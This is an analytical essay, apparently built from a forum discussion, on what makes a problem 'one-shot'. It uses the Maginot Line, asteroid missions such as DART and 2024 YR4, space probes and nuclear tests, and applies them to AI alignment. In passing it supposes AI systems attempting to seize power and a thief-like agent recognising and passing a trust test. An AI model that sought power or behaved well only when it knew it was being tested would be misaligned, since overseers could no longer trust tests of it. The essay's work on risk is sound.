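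The corrected history also gives a better example of the fallacy of composition, because a part succeeded while the whole failed. History Today's review of Kevin Passmore's *The Maginot Line* describes plaques at the fort of Schoenenbourg for defenders who were "handed over" to the enemy by France on 1 July 1940 "without having been defeated". The success may even have contributed to the failure, because nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on the Line at any given time and so could not be at Sedan. Passmore thinks that France overmanned it.

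The commenter also argued that French planners did not expect Germany to occupy Paris permanently, and thought that a defeated France would lose money and some colonies, as it might have in the previous war. If so, they did not know that their attempt was critical, because that depended on what the Germans intended to do after winning.

### Counting too few attempts

Yudkowsky writes that everything France tried, including the forts, the army reforms and the plans for a German invasion, "collectively formed a single shot". Grouping things this freely can turn any disaster into a one-shot problem, because everything that came before the disaster can be counted as one failed attempt. Chernobyl becomes a single attempt at running a reactor, and a bakery that goes bankrupt after selling bread for thirty years becomes a single attempt at baking.

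Another commenter made this error about Serbia (which the comment calls Yugoslavia) in the First World War. Serbia repelled several attacks before one succeeded, and the defenders learned something about the enemy and their own positions from each failed attack before the next. The commenter thought it made no difference whether the attacks were one wave or several, since Serbia lost the war either way. That is reasonable if the question is who won, but the distinction matters if the question is how many chances the defenders had to learn.

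People can also move the boundary between attempts after they know the result. One participant worried about this happening with AI. If several AI systems tried to seize power and failed, someone who believes that humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence could say that none of them was a real superintelligence, and keep saying so until one succeeded. The participant asked whether people would agree to call a system superintelligent only after it had taken over. If so, the claim that humanity gets only one chance could never turn out false.

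One commenter concluded that "one-shot" was a poor term because whether it is correct depends on how one divides the activity into shots. The commenter preferred "irretrievability". But changing the word does not remove the difficulty, because people who want to know whether they can learn by trial and error still have to know what counts as a trial.

### When a result can still change the next decision

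Yudkowsky's reply to another of the official's arguments partly explains where one attempt ends and the next begins. The official expects to learn from the invasion as it unfolds, since the Germans will cross the border one battalion at a time. Yudkowsky replies that France cannot watch the first battalion emerge from the Ardennes, learn how this new kind of war works and rebuild the Maginot Line before the next battalion emerges.

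This suggests a test based on facts rather than convenient grouping. *An attempt ends when people can observe its result and still use it to change what they do next.* Until then, everything they do is part of the same attempt, however many separate actions they take. Yudkowsky's grouping of the French forts, reforms and invasion plans as one attempt needed a reason, but it was right by this test, because most of their faults came to light only when the Germans attacked, and by then it was too late to redesign them.

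A battle usually counts as a separate attempt. In 1916 a small German party captured Fort Douaumont four days into the Battle of Verdun. The French could see they had lost it, still had an army, and eventually took it back.

Sometimes the number of attempts depends on which decision people might revise, and specifying that decision settles the count. Devereaux describes how Belgium built its forts at Liège and Namur to withstand the 21-centimetre guns of the 1880s. In August 1914 the Germans brought 42-centimetre guns. The last fort at Liège surrendered on 16 August, and Namur then fell in five days. Belgian commanders who had heard the news from Liège could in principle have placed their infantry differently at Namur, but they could not have thickened the concrete. The two sieges were therefore two attempts at commanding a garrison but only one at designing a fort.

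The French did have time to react to Liège. They concluded that forts could not hold out and removed most of the guns from the forts at Verdun, but those forts later proved much tougher than expected. So a result can change the next decision for the worse. The test requires only that people can act on what they observe, regardless of how much of the lesson still holds in the next attempt.

If a new attempt begins when people observe a failure and change what they do, France made two attempts to stop the German army in 1940, so Yudkowsky's claim that a country gets only one try in a serious war doesn't quite fit. After the defeat on the Meuse, the prime minister replaced Gamelin with General Maxime Weygand, and the army formed a new line on the Somme and the Aisne. But the second attempt was close to hopeless because France had lost many of the troops it needed in the first. France could try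 its pre-war plan only once. Whole wars are separate attempts if the country survives to prepare for the next one, as France did after 1918.

For the start-up, each shoe design is a separate attempt if the sales figures arrive while there is still money for another design. If the company orders all four designs before it has sold any shoes, they are one attempt. Once the money is gone, the founders may understand exactly what they did wrong, but the company can't use the lesson. An investor who owns shares in twenty start-ups can still apply it to the other nineteen.

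People have to apply the test before they begin, when they can ask what they would see if the plan were failing and what they could still change. Finding the last attempt afterwards does little to show that the problem was one-shot, because any series of attempts that ends in ruin has a last one, after which nobody could change anything.

### Several attempts at once

If people launch several interceptors at an asteroid together, they can't learn from the first miss before they launch the rest. By the test, this is one attempt with several chances of success. Launching the interceptors one at a time would give them several attempts.

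The difference can be large. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the design has a flaw that makes every interceptor miss, and that without the flaw each one hits with a probability of 62.5 per cent. One interceptor then has an even chance of success. Suppose also that after a first miss the engineers can always discover whether there is a flaw and correct it. The chance of at least one hit would be:

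| Interceptors available | All launched together | Launched one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 81% |
| 3 | 76% | 93% |
| 5 | 79% | 99% |

Interceptors launched together can never have more than an 80 per cent chance of success, however many there are, because either they all have the flaw or none does. Launching them one at a time removes this limit if the asteroid is far enough away. If it is not, launching them all at once is still much better than launching only one.

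When several laboratories are each building something that could kill everyone, all of them have to succeed. Spreading the projects out over time would help less than it does with interceptors, because later laboratories could learn from earlier successes and near misses but not from a complete failure, which would leave no survivors. The important distinction is whether one success is enough to save everyone or one failure is enough to kill everyone, and either can be true of simultaneous projects.

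*Simultaneity*, one of Matthew's six candidates for the meaning of "one-shot", could also mean that many parts have to work at the same moment. The forts around Liège nearly fit this description. Belgium had built them in a ring so they could support one another with artillery. On 7 August 1914 the Germans pushed through the gaps between them and took the city without capturing a single fort, then captured the forts one by one. Later in the war, armies dug several lines of trenches, one behind another. German doctrine eventually called for defenders to give up the front line, stop the attack at the second and counter-attack with reserves from the third. The defenders could see where the attack had come and respond to it, so they had more than one chance to stop it.

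Things that would have been separate attempts can therefore count as one if they happen at the same time, but that does not make the attempt critical. A shoe company that releases four designs in the same spring has made one attempt, and if all four sell badly, it may still have the money to try again next year. An attempt can also be critical without many things happening at once. The controllers of Viking 1, for example, lost it with an update to a single machine.

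## How far smaller, earlier attempts count

When people can observe a failure and change what they do next, they get another attempt, but what they learned may not hold in it. Matthew's puzzle about the small asteroid and GPT-2 depends on how much of what they learned still holds. It seems wrong to count either as the first attempt and the deadly one as merely a later attempt. But ignoring the earlier attempts can't be right either, because no two attempts are exactly alike, and if every difference made an attempt a first, nobody could practise anything.

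### First by degrees

One commenter on *Irretrievability* treated "first" as a matter of degree and wrote that an attempt is "more firsty if it's less like all previous tries put together". This property can be called novelty, meaning how much an attempt differs from all earlier attempts together in ways that affect its outcome.

Kokotajlo described the two ends of the scale. At one end, a rocket is launched into orbit when no earlier rocket has crossed the Kármán line, the conventional edge of space. The new rocket will spend months in vacuum, which is importantly different from the few minutes that earlier rockets spent in air. At the other end is a capsule built the same way as ten others that have already taken astronauts to the International Space Station and back. The astronauts are different this time, but nobody expects that to affect the flight.

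The word "together" matters because parts that have each worked separately may fail in combination. The Soviet N-1 Moon rocket blew up on all four of its flights. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay quotes an account of one of its flaws, in which the control computer ran at 1,000 hertz, which happened to match a vibration from the propulsion system, and an engine shut down at lift-off. Testing the computer or an engine alone would not have revealed this.

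The commenter who proposed the graded answer also imagined a series of three deadly asteroids. People see the first one ten years ahead, and it is small enough for nuclear explosives to stop. The second is similar, but people see it only six months ahead. The third is so big that all the nuclear weapons in the world would not stop it. By then people have stopped two asteroids, but the third is the most novel problem because it requires a method that nobody has ever used. The number of earlier attempts is therefore some evidence of how novel a problem is, but it isn't conclusive.

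GPT-2 can therefore count as an early attempt, but that doesn't make later attempts routine. People still disagree about how much anyone can learn from weaker AI systems, and counting models can't settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky similarly describes the Second World War as France's second "outing" against Germany but its first with the weapons and methods of that war.

### Novel, critical, or both

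Novelty and criticality can vary separately. NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), for example, was novel but not critical. In 2022 it struck a harmless asteroid to see whether the impact would change the asteroid's orbit.

| | Failure would probably rule out another attempt | Failure would leave people free to try again |
|---|---|---|
| **Very unlike earlier attempts** | The first deflection anyone has tried, on the last date when a mission could still save the Earth | DART |
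| **Much like many earlier attempts** | The same last-minute mission, after ten successful deflections of similar asteroids | An eleventh practice mission to a harmless asteroid |

The commenter who gave the example of the three asteroids would apply "one-shot" only to the top left cell, while Yudkowsky seems to include the whole left column. Another participant had thought Yudkowsky's term also meant that people could not practise on anything relevantly similar, and Yudkowsky answered "No!" He wrote that the Maginot Line differs from city policing because the country falls if the Line fails, not because war changes much faster than crime. He added that war changes fast enough. The participant accepted this and called the difference between practice and the real thing a separate curse that makes a critical attempt more dangerous.

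People describe practice differently under the two usages. Under Yudkowsky's usage, ten earlier deflections make a one-shot problem easier, while under the other they may turn it into an ordinary problem with a terrible penalty for failure. Kokotajlo follows the second usage when he says that realistic tests can make a "first critical try" no longer a first.

Matthew listed *uniqueness* among the possible meanings of "one-shot". Taken literally, uniqueness excludes nothing. The sip of bottled water that counted earlier as a critical attempt, an example from Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, is unique because nobody has drunk from that bottle before, even though the drinker has drunk from many like it. To be useful, uniqueness has to mean a high degree of novelty, and then it describes only the top row of the table. DART was nearly as unique as a space mission can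 be, but if the spacecraft had missed, NASA could have built another.

### Ten successes, or one

A simple model can show how much difference novelty makes. Suppose people know nothing about some kind of attempt except that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. Let *p* be its unknown chance of success, and suppose that before the first attempt every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally credible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*, so each possible value of *p* now deserves credence in proportion to *pⁿ*. The chance that the next attempt fails is the average of 1 − *p* with those weights:

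∫(1 − *p*)*pⁿ* d*p* / ∫*pⁿ* d*p* = [1/(*n* + 1) − 1/(*n* + 2)] / [1/(*n* + 1)] = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no experience at all, the forecast is a 50 per cent chance of failure. After ten successes it is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

The formula 1/(*n* + 2), for the chance of failure after *n* successes, treats the next attempt as one more of the same kind. To allow for novelty, we can give each earlier attempt a relevance *w*, from 0 if it has no bearing on the next attempt to 1 if it was like the next attempt in everything that matters. Replacing *n* with *wn* gives a failure chance of 1/(*wn* + 2). At *w* = 0.1, ten successes count as one, and the forecast chance of failure rises from 8 to 33 per cent.

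| Earlier successes | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 14% | 33% | 48% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

Bringing the forecast down to 1 per cent takes 98 successes if each is fully relevant and 980 if each is one-tenth relevant. If the earlier attempts differ in relevance, *wn* becomes the sum of their weights.

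The model does not determine the weight *w*, so two people who agree on the record and the formula can choose different weights and reach forecasts of 8 and 33 per cent. One participant in the discussion suspected that disagreements about one-shot problems often have this form. People may roughly agree on how similar two situations are, but disagree about how much chance of success that similarity gives them.

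The starting point is also an assumption. The formula gives the capsule with ten successful predecessors an 8 per cent chance of failing, which is surely too high. Its engineers know far more than the number of past successes, since they have tested the parts and understand most of what the capsule does. The record is also a weak guide for critical attempts, because if an earlier failure would have killed everyone, anyone alive to consult the record will find only successes.

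A single weight can also mislead when all the earlier attempts lacked the same thing. Suppose a machine has an old part, which has worked *n* times under fully relevant conditions, and a new part that nobody has tried. Both have to work. If the formula applies to each part separately, the machine fails with probability

1 − ½ × (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The chance of failure is 54 per cent after ten successes with the old part, and still slightly above 50 per cent after a thousand. More practice with the old part hardly helps, because the danger is in the new one.

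### What one small asteroid taught

DART succeeded once, so the formula gives a one-in-three chance that an identical mission would fail. Scientists learned much more than that from the mission because they measured what happened. The spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, at more than 22,000 kilometres an hour on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026), the collision shortened this by 33 minutes. NASA had picked a pair of asteroids so that scientists could time the orbit with telescopes on Earth and work out how hard the push had been.

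*Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (2023), which describes DART, the first full-scale test, concludes that hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft is a viable way to defend the Earth. DART's navigation system first detected the asteroid Dimorphos 73 minutes before impact and began autonomously steering the spacecraft towards it 23 minutes later. This self-steering should also work for larger asteroids, which are easier to see and hit.

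Larger asteroids are harder to move. One ten times as wide as Dimorphos and equally dense has a thousand times the mass, so the same push would change its speed by only a thousandth as much. Deflecting it would take a far heavier or faster spacecraft, a series of them, or nuclear explosives, which DART did not test.

The strength of the push depends on the asteroid as well as the spacecraft. Debris flying back out of the crater pushes the asteroid forwards, much as firing a bullet makes a gun recoil. *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) is about this effect. A larger asteroid has stronger gravity and would hold on to more of its debris. The push also depends on the asteroid's material. Before the impact, Stickle, DeCoster and colleagues modelled how such properties would affect the result in *Effects of impact and target parameters on the results of a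 kinetic impactor* (2022). But DART struck only one asteroid, and the impact destroyed the spacecraft.

The European Space Agency sent a spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the asteroid Dimorphos after DART hit it. Hera's project scientist, Michael Kueppers, explained in Space.com's *Asteroid-smash aftermath* that it would measure properties such as strength and porosity so that scientists could extrapolate from DART to other asteroids. Hera would also measure the mass of Dimorphos. Scientists know how much the asteroid's speed changed, but they need its precise mass to calculate exactly how much momentum it received.

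Hera's first close-up results, which the agency presented on 25 November 2026, show how much was still unknown about DART, a test that worked. The crater is the size of a sports stadium and spans the full width of Dimorphos, according to El Español's *La sonda de DART provocó un cráter "del tamaño de un estadio deportivo"* (2026). The side that DART hit is flat, while the boulder fields elsewhere look much as they did in 2022. Dimorphos now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of unexpected boulders, each several metres across, surround the asteroid pair. On the day of the presentation, Hera's principal investigator, Patrick Michel, said in Space.com's *Watch live* (2026) that the open questions still included the asteroid's mass and which of its properties explain its response.

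DART is still relevant to a large asteroid, but *w* differs between parts of the job. It is close to 1 for finding and hitting the target, and much lower for predicting how a bigger body, or one of another material, will respond. Further tests could raise the lower figure. One commenter expected practice to carry over well, because the task is only "deflecting mostly-ballistic space rocks", and suggested that people might even practise on the asteroid that threatened them. That would depend on how much warning they had.

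### Eleven months without gravity

The people who built Mars Observer had a lot of relevant experience, but it did not prevent the probe's loss. NASA approved the mission in 1984, spent 813 million dollars on it, launched the probe in September 1992 and lost it 330 days later. Yudkowsky says the most likely cause was that a valve leaked, fuel and oxidiser vapours slowly collected in the feed lines, and the vapours exploded when the engine restarted near Mars.

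Engineers on Earth can spin a probe in a centrifuge to imitate the stress of a launch and test it in a vacuum chamber, but they can't reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use a distribution shift. Statistical guarantees from the tests don't carry over to the new conditions. If a valve holds in a thousand tests under gravity, an engineer can put an upper limit on how often it leaks under gravity, but that limit doesn't show how the same leak behaves in weightlessness. This case resembles the machine with one old part and one new one, except that the new element was a condition rather than a component.

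Yudkowsky concludes that NASA had learned *something* from earlier probes but not *enough*. Without those probes, the tests and the physics, he says, the mission would have failed much sooner. He complains that when people hear that NASA hadn't learned enough, they often answer as though he had said it learned nothing. The distinction is fair. However, a lost probe can only show that transfer, the part of earlier learning that holds in the new attempt, fell short in that case, and can't show how often that happens.

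Small satellites provide at least a rough frequency. The former aerospace engineer discussed cubesats, very small satellites that universities and companies assemble from off-the-shelf components. Up to about 2009, roughly half of them either never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. Later the figure was around 20 per cent. (One half is also what the formula gives for people with no relevant experience, but this is presumably a coincidence.)

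The engineer did not think that beginners had become much better. Some serious companies had started launching large numbers of identical cubesats and worked hard on them. Universities could also buy increasingly complete kits with parts that had flown before, so a student team's first satellite might be the supplier's fiftieth attempt. The engineer guessed that the failure rate among the remaining, truly naive teams would be well over 50 per cent and perhaps 80. These are one person's estimates, and the failure rate depends heavily on who counts as naive.

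Experience from earlier attempts reduces novelty only for people who have access to it. A student team that builds its whole satellite itself and reads nothing about earlier failures is making something close to a first attempt, however many satellites other people have launched. Building from a kit lets the team use lessons that its members never learned.

### When a calculation can replace a trial

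People sometimes get things right the first time without a close precedent. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible, and plausible discoveries are often inevitable*, an essay on an online forum, points out that engineers do not need to build the same bridge a hundred times to know it will stand if the blueprints are good enough, and that researchers knew a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere before they set one off. One respondent replied by citing space probes and other projects that failed completely despite brilliant engineers and years of work. Both sides have real cases, so the useful question is when a calculation can replace a trial.

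*Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) describes two calculations from the early nuclear age, one right and one wrong, that help show how far smaller, earlier attempts count. In the correct one, the 1946 Los Alamos report LA-602, physicists examined whether a thermonuclear explosion, in which light atomic nuclei fuse, could ignite the nitrogen in the air and end almost all life on Earth. A nuclear fire can spread through the air only if the reacting nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. The physicists found that the loss was greater than the gain at any temperature the air might reach. They concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, and it never has.

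The wrong calculation was for Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But the other form, lithium-7, turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they had expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some, though the number of deaths is disputed.

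Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about the lithium and not about the nitrogen. Luck may have played some part, but the two calculations also differed. The designers needed a good value for every reaction that mattered to predict Castle Bravo's yield, and one bad value made the prediction wrong. The physicists could rule out igniting the atmosphere without knowing how fast nitrogen reacts, by assuming a generously high rate and checking that the fire would still go out. A bound of this kind can hold even when much is unknown, if the margin is wide. But a reaction that nobody had thought of could have made the bound wrong too, and Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists could misjudge a reaction.

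The possibility of a flaw in a safety argument limits how reassuring its calculation can be. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, so checking the argument again is worth more than refining its answer.

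Byrnes thinks the physicists could not have replaced the calculation with a series of smaller bombs. If people fear that a bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere, he wrote, it does not help to test one with a tenth of that yield, then two-tenths, and so on. If ignition happens above some yield, the series will reach that yield just as surely as a single large test would, even though nine earlier successes might look like a respectable record under the formula. The small tests reduce the danger only if they give people information they can act on, such as a measurement showing that the margin is shrinking. Byrnes asks for a plausible mechanism by which the earlier steps make the later ones safer, and anyone defending a high value of *w* needs one too.

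Bridges work on the first attempt because engineers can use theory to apply the results of earlier trials to a new design. Steel in a new bridge behaves like steel in a testing machine, and engineers can use mechanics to calculate how loads combine. The theory also identifies which differences between the old trials and the new bridge matter, such as the length of the span, and which don't, such as the colour of the paint.

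Yudkowsky describes metallurgists before the twentieth century mixing and heating metals and recording which recipes worked, without being able to predict the crystal structure of a new alloy. An unfamiliar alloy therefore needed its own trial. He also imagines someone asking aerospace engineers to use their space probe methods to build a contagious virus that makes people immortal. They would have to refuse, because a probe starts from an idea that science strongly implies would work if nothing surprising happened, and nobody has such an idea for the virus.

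Even a mathematical proof of safety rests on assumptions that have to be tested. One commenter who hopes for such proofs compared them to proofs in cryptography. A mathematician can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, but programmers still have to make sure that the actual system satisfies them. Similarly, a perfect proof that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons if lithium-7 were inert would not have protected anybody, because the lithium-7 did react.

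### Nothing is wholly unprecedented

Another commenter cited Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, as saying that nothing is truly unique and that people can usually learn something from similar cases. Forecasters call a set of comparable cases a reference class. Someone who knows only that a satellite is an early cubesat can start with a failure rate of about half and adjust from there. The commenter inferred that anyone who expects one future step to differ crucially from all earlier ones has to argue for it, and that experience with forecasting makes such claims suspect.

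The claim that "people can learn something" from earlier attempts is a sound warning against lazy claims of uniqueness, and it agrees with the graded account of novelty. But it means only that *w* is above zero. At *w* = 0.01, people learn something from each of ten successes, yet their forecast of failure falls only from 50 per cent to 48. Somebody who expects the next step to be like the last ones is also making a claim about *w*, and that claim needs support too.

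Reference classes do not determine how much weight earlier attempts deserve either, because most attempts belong to several classes. A naive team that launched a cubesat after 2009 belonged to a class in which about 20 per cent failed. If the former aerospace engineer is right, it also belonged to a smaller class in which perhaps 80 per cent failed. The smaller class is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and someone has to judge which cases belong in it.

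A forecast also depends on what the forecaster counts as a failure. Nielsen mentions asbestos, leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT, and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The inventors all meant to help, but millions of people suffered. Humanity's record with new technologies is perfect if only extinction counts as failure, but much worse if serious harm that the inventors did not foresee also counts. The record of unforeseen harm is probably more informative about a new technology powerful enough for such harm to cause extinction, because people would be as likely as before to overlook something.

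### Making the rehearsal more like the real thing

If novelty consists of differences that affect the outcome, people can reduce it by making their tests match the real situation in those respects. Kokotajlo suggests running massive, realistic tests of situations very similar to the one that matters. In his comparison, a car that has only run for a day in the workshop still faces fairly novel conditions during ten years of Texas dust and Canadian snow. Driving a prototype through dust and snow first makes those conditions less novel.

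Suppose there are five differences between a test and the real attempt, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of ruining the attempt. The attempt then has a 41 per cent chance of failing, even if the test went perfectly. A test that removes three of the differences lowers this to 19 per cent, while repeating the original test a hundred times leaves it at 41 per cent.

A test need not be realistic in every respect. Kokotajlo notes that engineers can send a dummy into space instead of an astronaut because the passenger's mass affects the rocket but the passenger's thoughts don't. Other differences between a test and the real attempt are harder to remove. The former aerospace engineer mentions solar panels that unfold in orbit, whose parts are often too delicate to move the same way under Earth's gravity. People also can't plan to remove differences they haven't thought of.

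Critical attempts are also harder to test for because, as Yudkowsky points out, a test that people can safely fail differs from the real attempt at least in being safe. How much this matters depends on why the test is safe. DART was safe because Dimorphos was not heading for the Earth, and a rock responds to an impact in the same way wherever it is heading. A small bomb is safe because it releases less energy, but energy is what might ignite the air. Yudkowsky's example is a person who wants to look after a billion dollars. Lending that person ten dollars first is safe because the sum is small, but an honest person and a patient thief would both return it. This test is especially awkward because the thief can recognise it as a test.

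## Suddenness, deadlines and the time to correct

People who overlook something in their tests can still save a project if they notice the failure early and have time to act. This may be why "one-shot" so often suggests something sudden. Yudkowsky includes speed in his list of curses as "Murphy's Curse of Rapidity", and *suddenness* is the first of Matthew's candidate meanings for the term. But whether a process is sudden depends on how long people need to respond. Six months is enough time to evacuate a town but far too little to design a spacecraft.

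Let *T* be the time from the onset of a failure to the point of no return, the moment after which no available action can prevent the catastrophe. Let *D* be the time from onset until somebody detects the failure, and *R* the time from then until a remedy is in place. People can correct the failure only if

*D* + *R* < *T*.

*R* covers deciding, building and delivering, so for an asteroid, *T* ends at the last moment when hitting it would still work, well after the last useful launch. People need to know whether the time between noticing the trouble and the point of no return is longer than *R*. They can know this without agreeing on when the failure began, because moving the onset back by ten years adds ten years to both *D* and *T*.

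### Three seconds and thirty years

Kokotajlo compares the race to build AI to driving across a city at 80 miles an hour instead of 30, when the driver takes about a second to react. Suppose the driver is doing 30 when a child steps out 40 metres ahead. The car would reach the child in three seconds, but it needs about 13 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake within two. A one-second reaction is fast enough. At 80 miles an hour the car needs about 90 metres to stop, so the driver would have had to brake before the child appeared.

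Machines can work within much shorter times. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, considered exploding a nuclear device beside an asteroid about 60 metres wide. The device would have 9 milliseconds to go off close enough if it flew past at 10 kilometres a second and the asteroid had its highest plausible mass. Their simulated radar trigger had less than one chance in 10,000 of missing the asteroid's echo at that speed, but always missed it at 30 kilometres a second.

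A slow failure can still be too fast to correct. If children were accidentally engineered to be callous, detecting the fault would take about 20 years. Suppose that agreeing on the cause and ending the programme would take another 15, but that after 30 years the engineered people would hold enough important posts to keep the programme going. Correction would then take 35 years and come five years too late, even though nothing dramatic happened in any single year. A test that revealed the fault at age five would leave ten years to spare.

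### Drift and correction

One commenter under *Irretrievability* thought that the word "oneshotness" obscured a problem in control theory, the study of keeping a system on course by measuring how far it has strayed and pushing it back. On this view, people lose a project when it goes off course faster than they can correct it. Once Viking 1 lost its only channel for corrections, nobody could correct it. The drift in Mars Observer went on for eleven months without any sensor detecting it. France expected the Germans to advance more slowly than they did and its own army to respond faster.

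Suppose a system drifts off course by *r* units a day and is lost once it has strayed by *M* units. A controller can push it back by at most *c* units a day. If *c* is greater than *r*, the controller can save the system as long as it starts within *T* = *M*/*r* days, which is 20 days if *M* = 100 and *r* = 5. If *c* is smaller than *r*, the controller can only slow the drift, and the point of no return comes at the beginning. For example, if *c* is 4 and the controller starts after eight days, the system is already 40 units off course and is lost 60 days later. The decline over those 60 days is gradual and visible, but the correction is too weak to stop it.

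The commenter calls this a "stability margin failure", which is looser than the usual engineering sense. Engineers normally use "stability margin" for how much extra delay or amplification a system of corrections can tolerate before the corrections themselves make the swings grow. A late response can do harm of its own. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, the water stays cold, so the bather keeps turning up the heat, and then all the heat arrives at once.

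The control-theory reading replaces an argument about words with one about rates that people can try to estimate. The commenter thought most of the disagreement over AI was about those rates, and that most reasonable people accept that some situations are beyond recovery. But the reading explains only how people lose control of a system, not whether they can start again with another one, as NASA did after Mars Observer. They still need to ask whether the attempt was critical.

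### An interceptor and a shield

The commenter who compared an interceptor with a shield close to the Earth classed the asteroid itself as a time limit. We can call this a deadline problem, because people can try again after a failure, but only until time runs out. Depending on how much warning they get, they might have time for two missions, one or none. The commenter put global warming in the same class, though a climate threshold could complicate that.

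With ten more years of warning, people could launch an interceptor mission, study the result and launch another. If they were relying on the shield, they could build it more carefully and perhaps put a second one behind it, but they would still learn whether either worked only when the asteroid arrived. The commenter thought the shield was different because waiting to see whether it works uses up the remaining time, which isn't quite right, since the time would pass anyway. The commenter also noted the similarity to the Maginot Line, which had its real test in the event it was built for.

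The last interceptor is as critical as the shield, because nobody can launch another if it misses. People can make an interceptor mission less critical by finding the asteroid sooner or building interceptors faster. To make the shield less critical, however, they would have to find a way to test it sooner, perhaps by throwing smaller rocks at it, and then judge how much they could infer from the results about the asteroid.

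### How many missions a warning allows

The number of attempts is roughly the warning time divided by the time needed to build a mission, fly it and assess the result, rounded down. Barbee and colleagues give three to five years as the typical time to build an interplanetary spacecraft. Suppose the flight takes a year and a half and the assessment six months. The number of attempts would then be:

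| Usable warning | Each spacecraft takes 5 years to build | Each takes 3 years | Spacecraft stand ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 years | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 14 years | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 25 years | 3 | 5 | 12 |

Warning is useful only while hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft could still prevent the impact, and that time may run out years before the asteroid arrives. The table also assumes that a spacecraft can leave as soon as it is ready, but it can launch only when the planets and the asteroid are in suitable positions. NASA (2023) wrote in the briefing for an exercise with an imaginary asteroid, "The launch times cannot move". A spacecraft that is a month late may have to wait years for the next opportunity.

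In another exercise, in April 2024, the imaginary asteroid was due to hit the Earth in July 2038. The handout from NASA lists four launch dates for an impactor, a spacecraft that pushes the asteroid by hitting it:

- September 2027, arriving in July 2028
- May 2029, arriving in January 2031
- July 2032, arriving in July 2033
- August 2034, arriving in January 2036

If these were the only launch dates, engineers who needed three years to build each spacecraft would get two attempts, because they could use the first date, learn from the result and have a redesigned spacecraft ready for the third. If they needed five years, they would get only one, because the first spacecraft would leave in May 2029 and its successor would be ready in 2036, too late for the last date. With spares in storage that needed only small changes, they could use all four dates. Fourteen years' warning could therefore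 allow between one and four attempts, depending on how quickly people can build. Three years is optimistic, since NASA described a schedule of about that length as "aggressive" in its slides for the exercise.

Launching several spacecraft together allows no learning between attempts, and it may not add chances of success either, because moving the asteroid may take all of them. In the 2024 exercise, one or two impactors would be enough in the middle case, but the 90th-percentile case, presumably a much heavier asteroid, would take at least seven. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier exercise scenario in which one impactor failed at launch, two broke down on the way, and the others accidentally broke up the asteroid. No working spacecraft remained, and nobody had sent the nuclear devices because people were still arguing about them.

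### What happened with 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, the 60-metre asteroid in the nuclear calculation, on 27 December 2024. Orbit calculations soon showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. An asteroid of this size could devastate a city but not end civilisation. A larger one would be easier to find early but harder to move, so this timeline does not apply directly to an extinction risk. It still shows how much time people can lose before they know whether they need a mission.

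*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how astronomers raced to measure the asteroid's position as it faded. Observers announced the discovery within 12 hours. But the International Asteroid Warning Network did not issue its notice of a possible impact until 29 January, after the estimated chance had passed 1 per cent, and by then only larger telescopes could still observe the asteroid. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. The chance of an impact peaked at about 3 per cent on 18 February, and by 23 February new measurements had ruled out an impact. A ground-based telescope last detected the asteroid one month later, before it became too faint.

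Astronomers could next observe the asteroid from the ground around June 2028. If the February measurements had been less decisive, people might have spent more than three of the eight years of warning not knowing whether it would hit the Earth. A similar uncertainty did arise about the Moon. As the danger to the Earth disappeared, astronomers found a chance of about 4 per cent that the asteroid would hit the Moon on the same day, which could have thrown debris at satellites and astronauts.

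Barbee and colleagues studied how to prevent the lunar impact, and found that a gentle push would stop being enough years beforehand. In the least favourable case for an impactor, changing the asteroid's speed by 0.22 centimetres a second would be enough in November 2028. Fifty days before the impact, the change would have to be 310 centimetres a second, about 1,400 times as much. By their rule of thumb, changing the asteroid's speed by more than a tenth of its escape velocity, the speed at which debris leaves it for good, risks breaking it up by accident. For an asteroid of middling mass, the necessary push would pass that limit in March 2029, more than three and a half years before the impact.

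They judged deflection impractical and turned to smashing the asteroid into small, widely scattered pieces. This could be done much later than deflection, though they wanted it done at least three months before the asteroid's impact. The last suitable launch dates were late 2031 for a nuclear mission and April 2032 for an impactor. If people had waited until June 2028 for certainty before starting to build, they would have had one attempt if building took three years and none if it took five.

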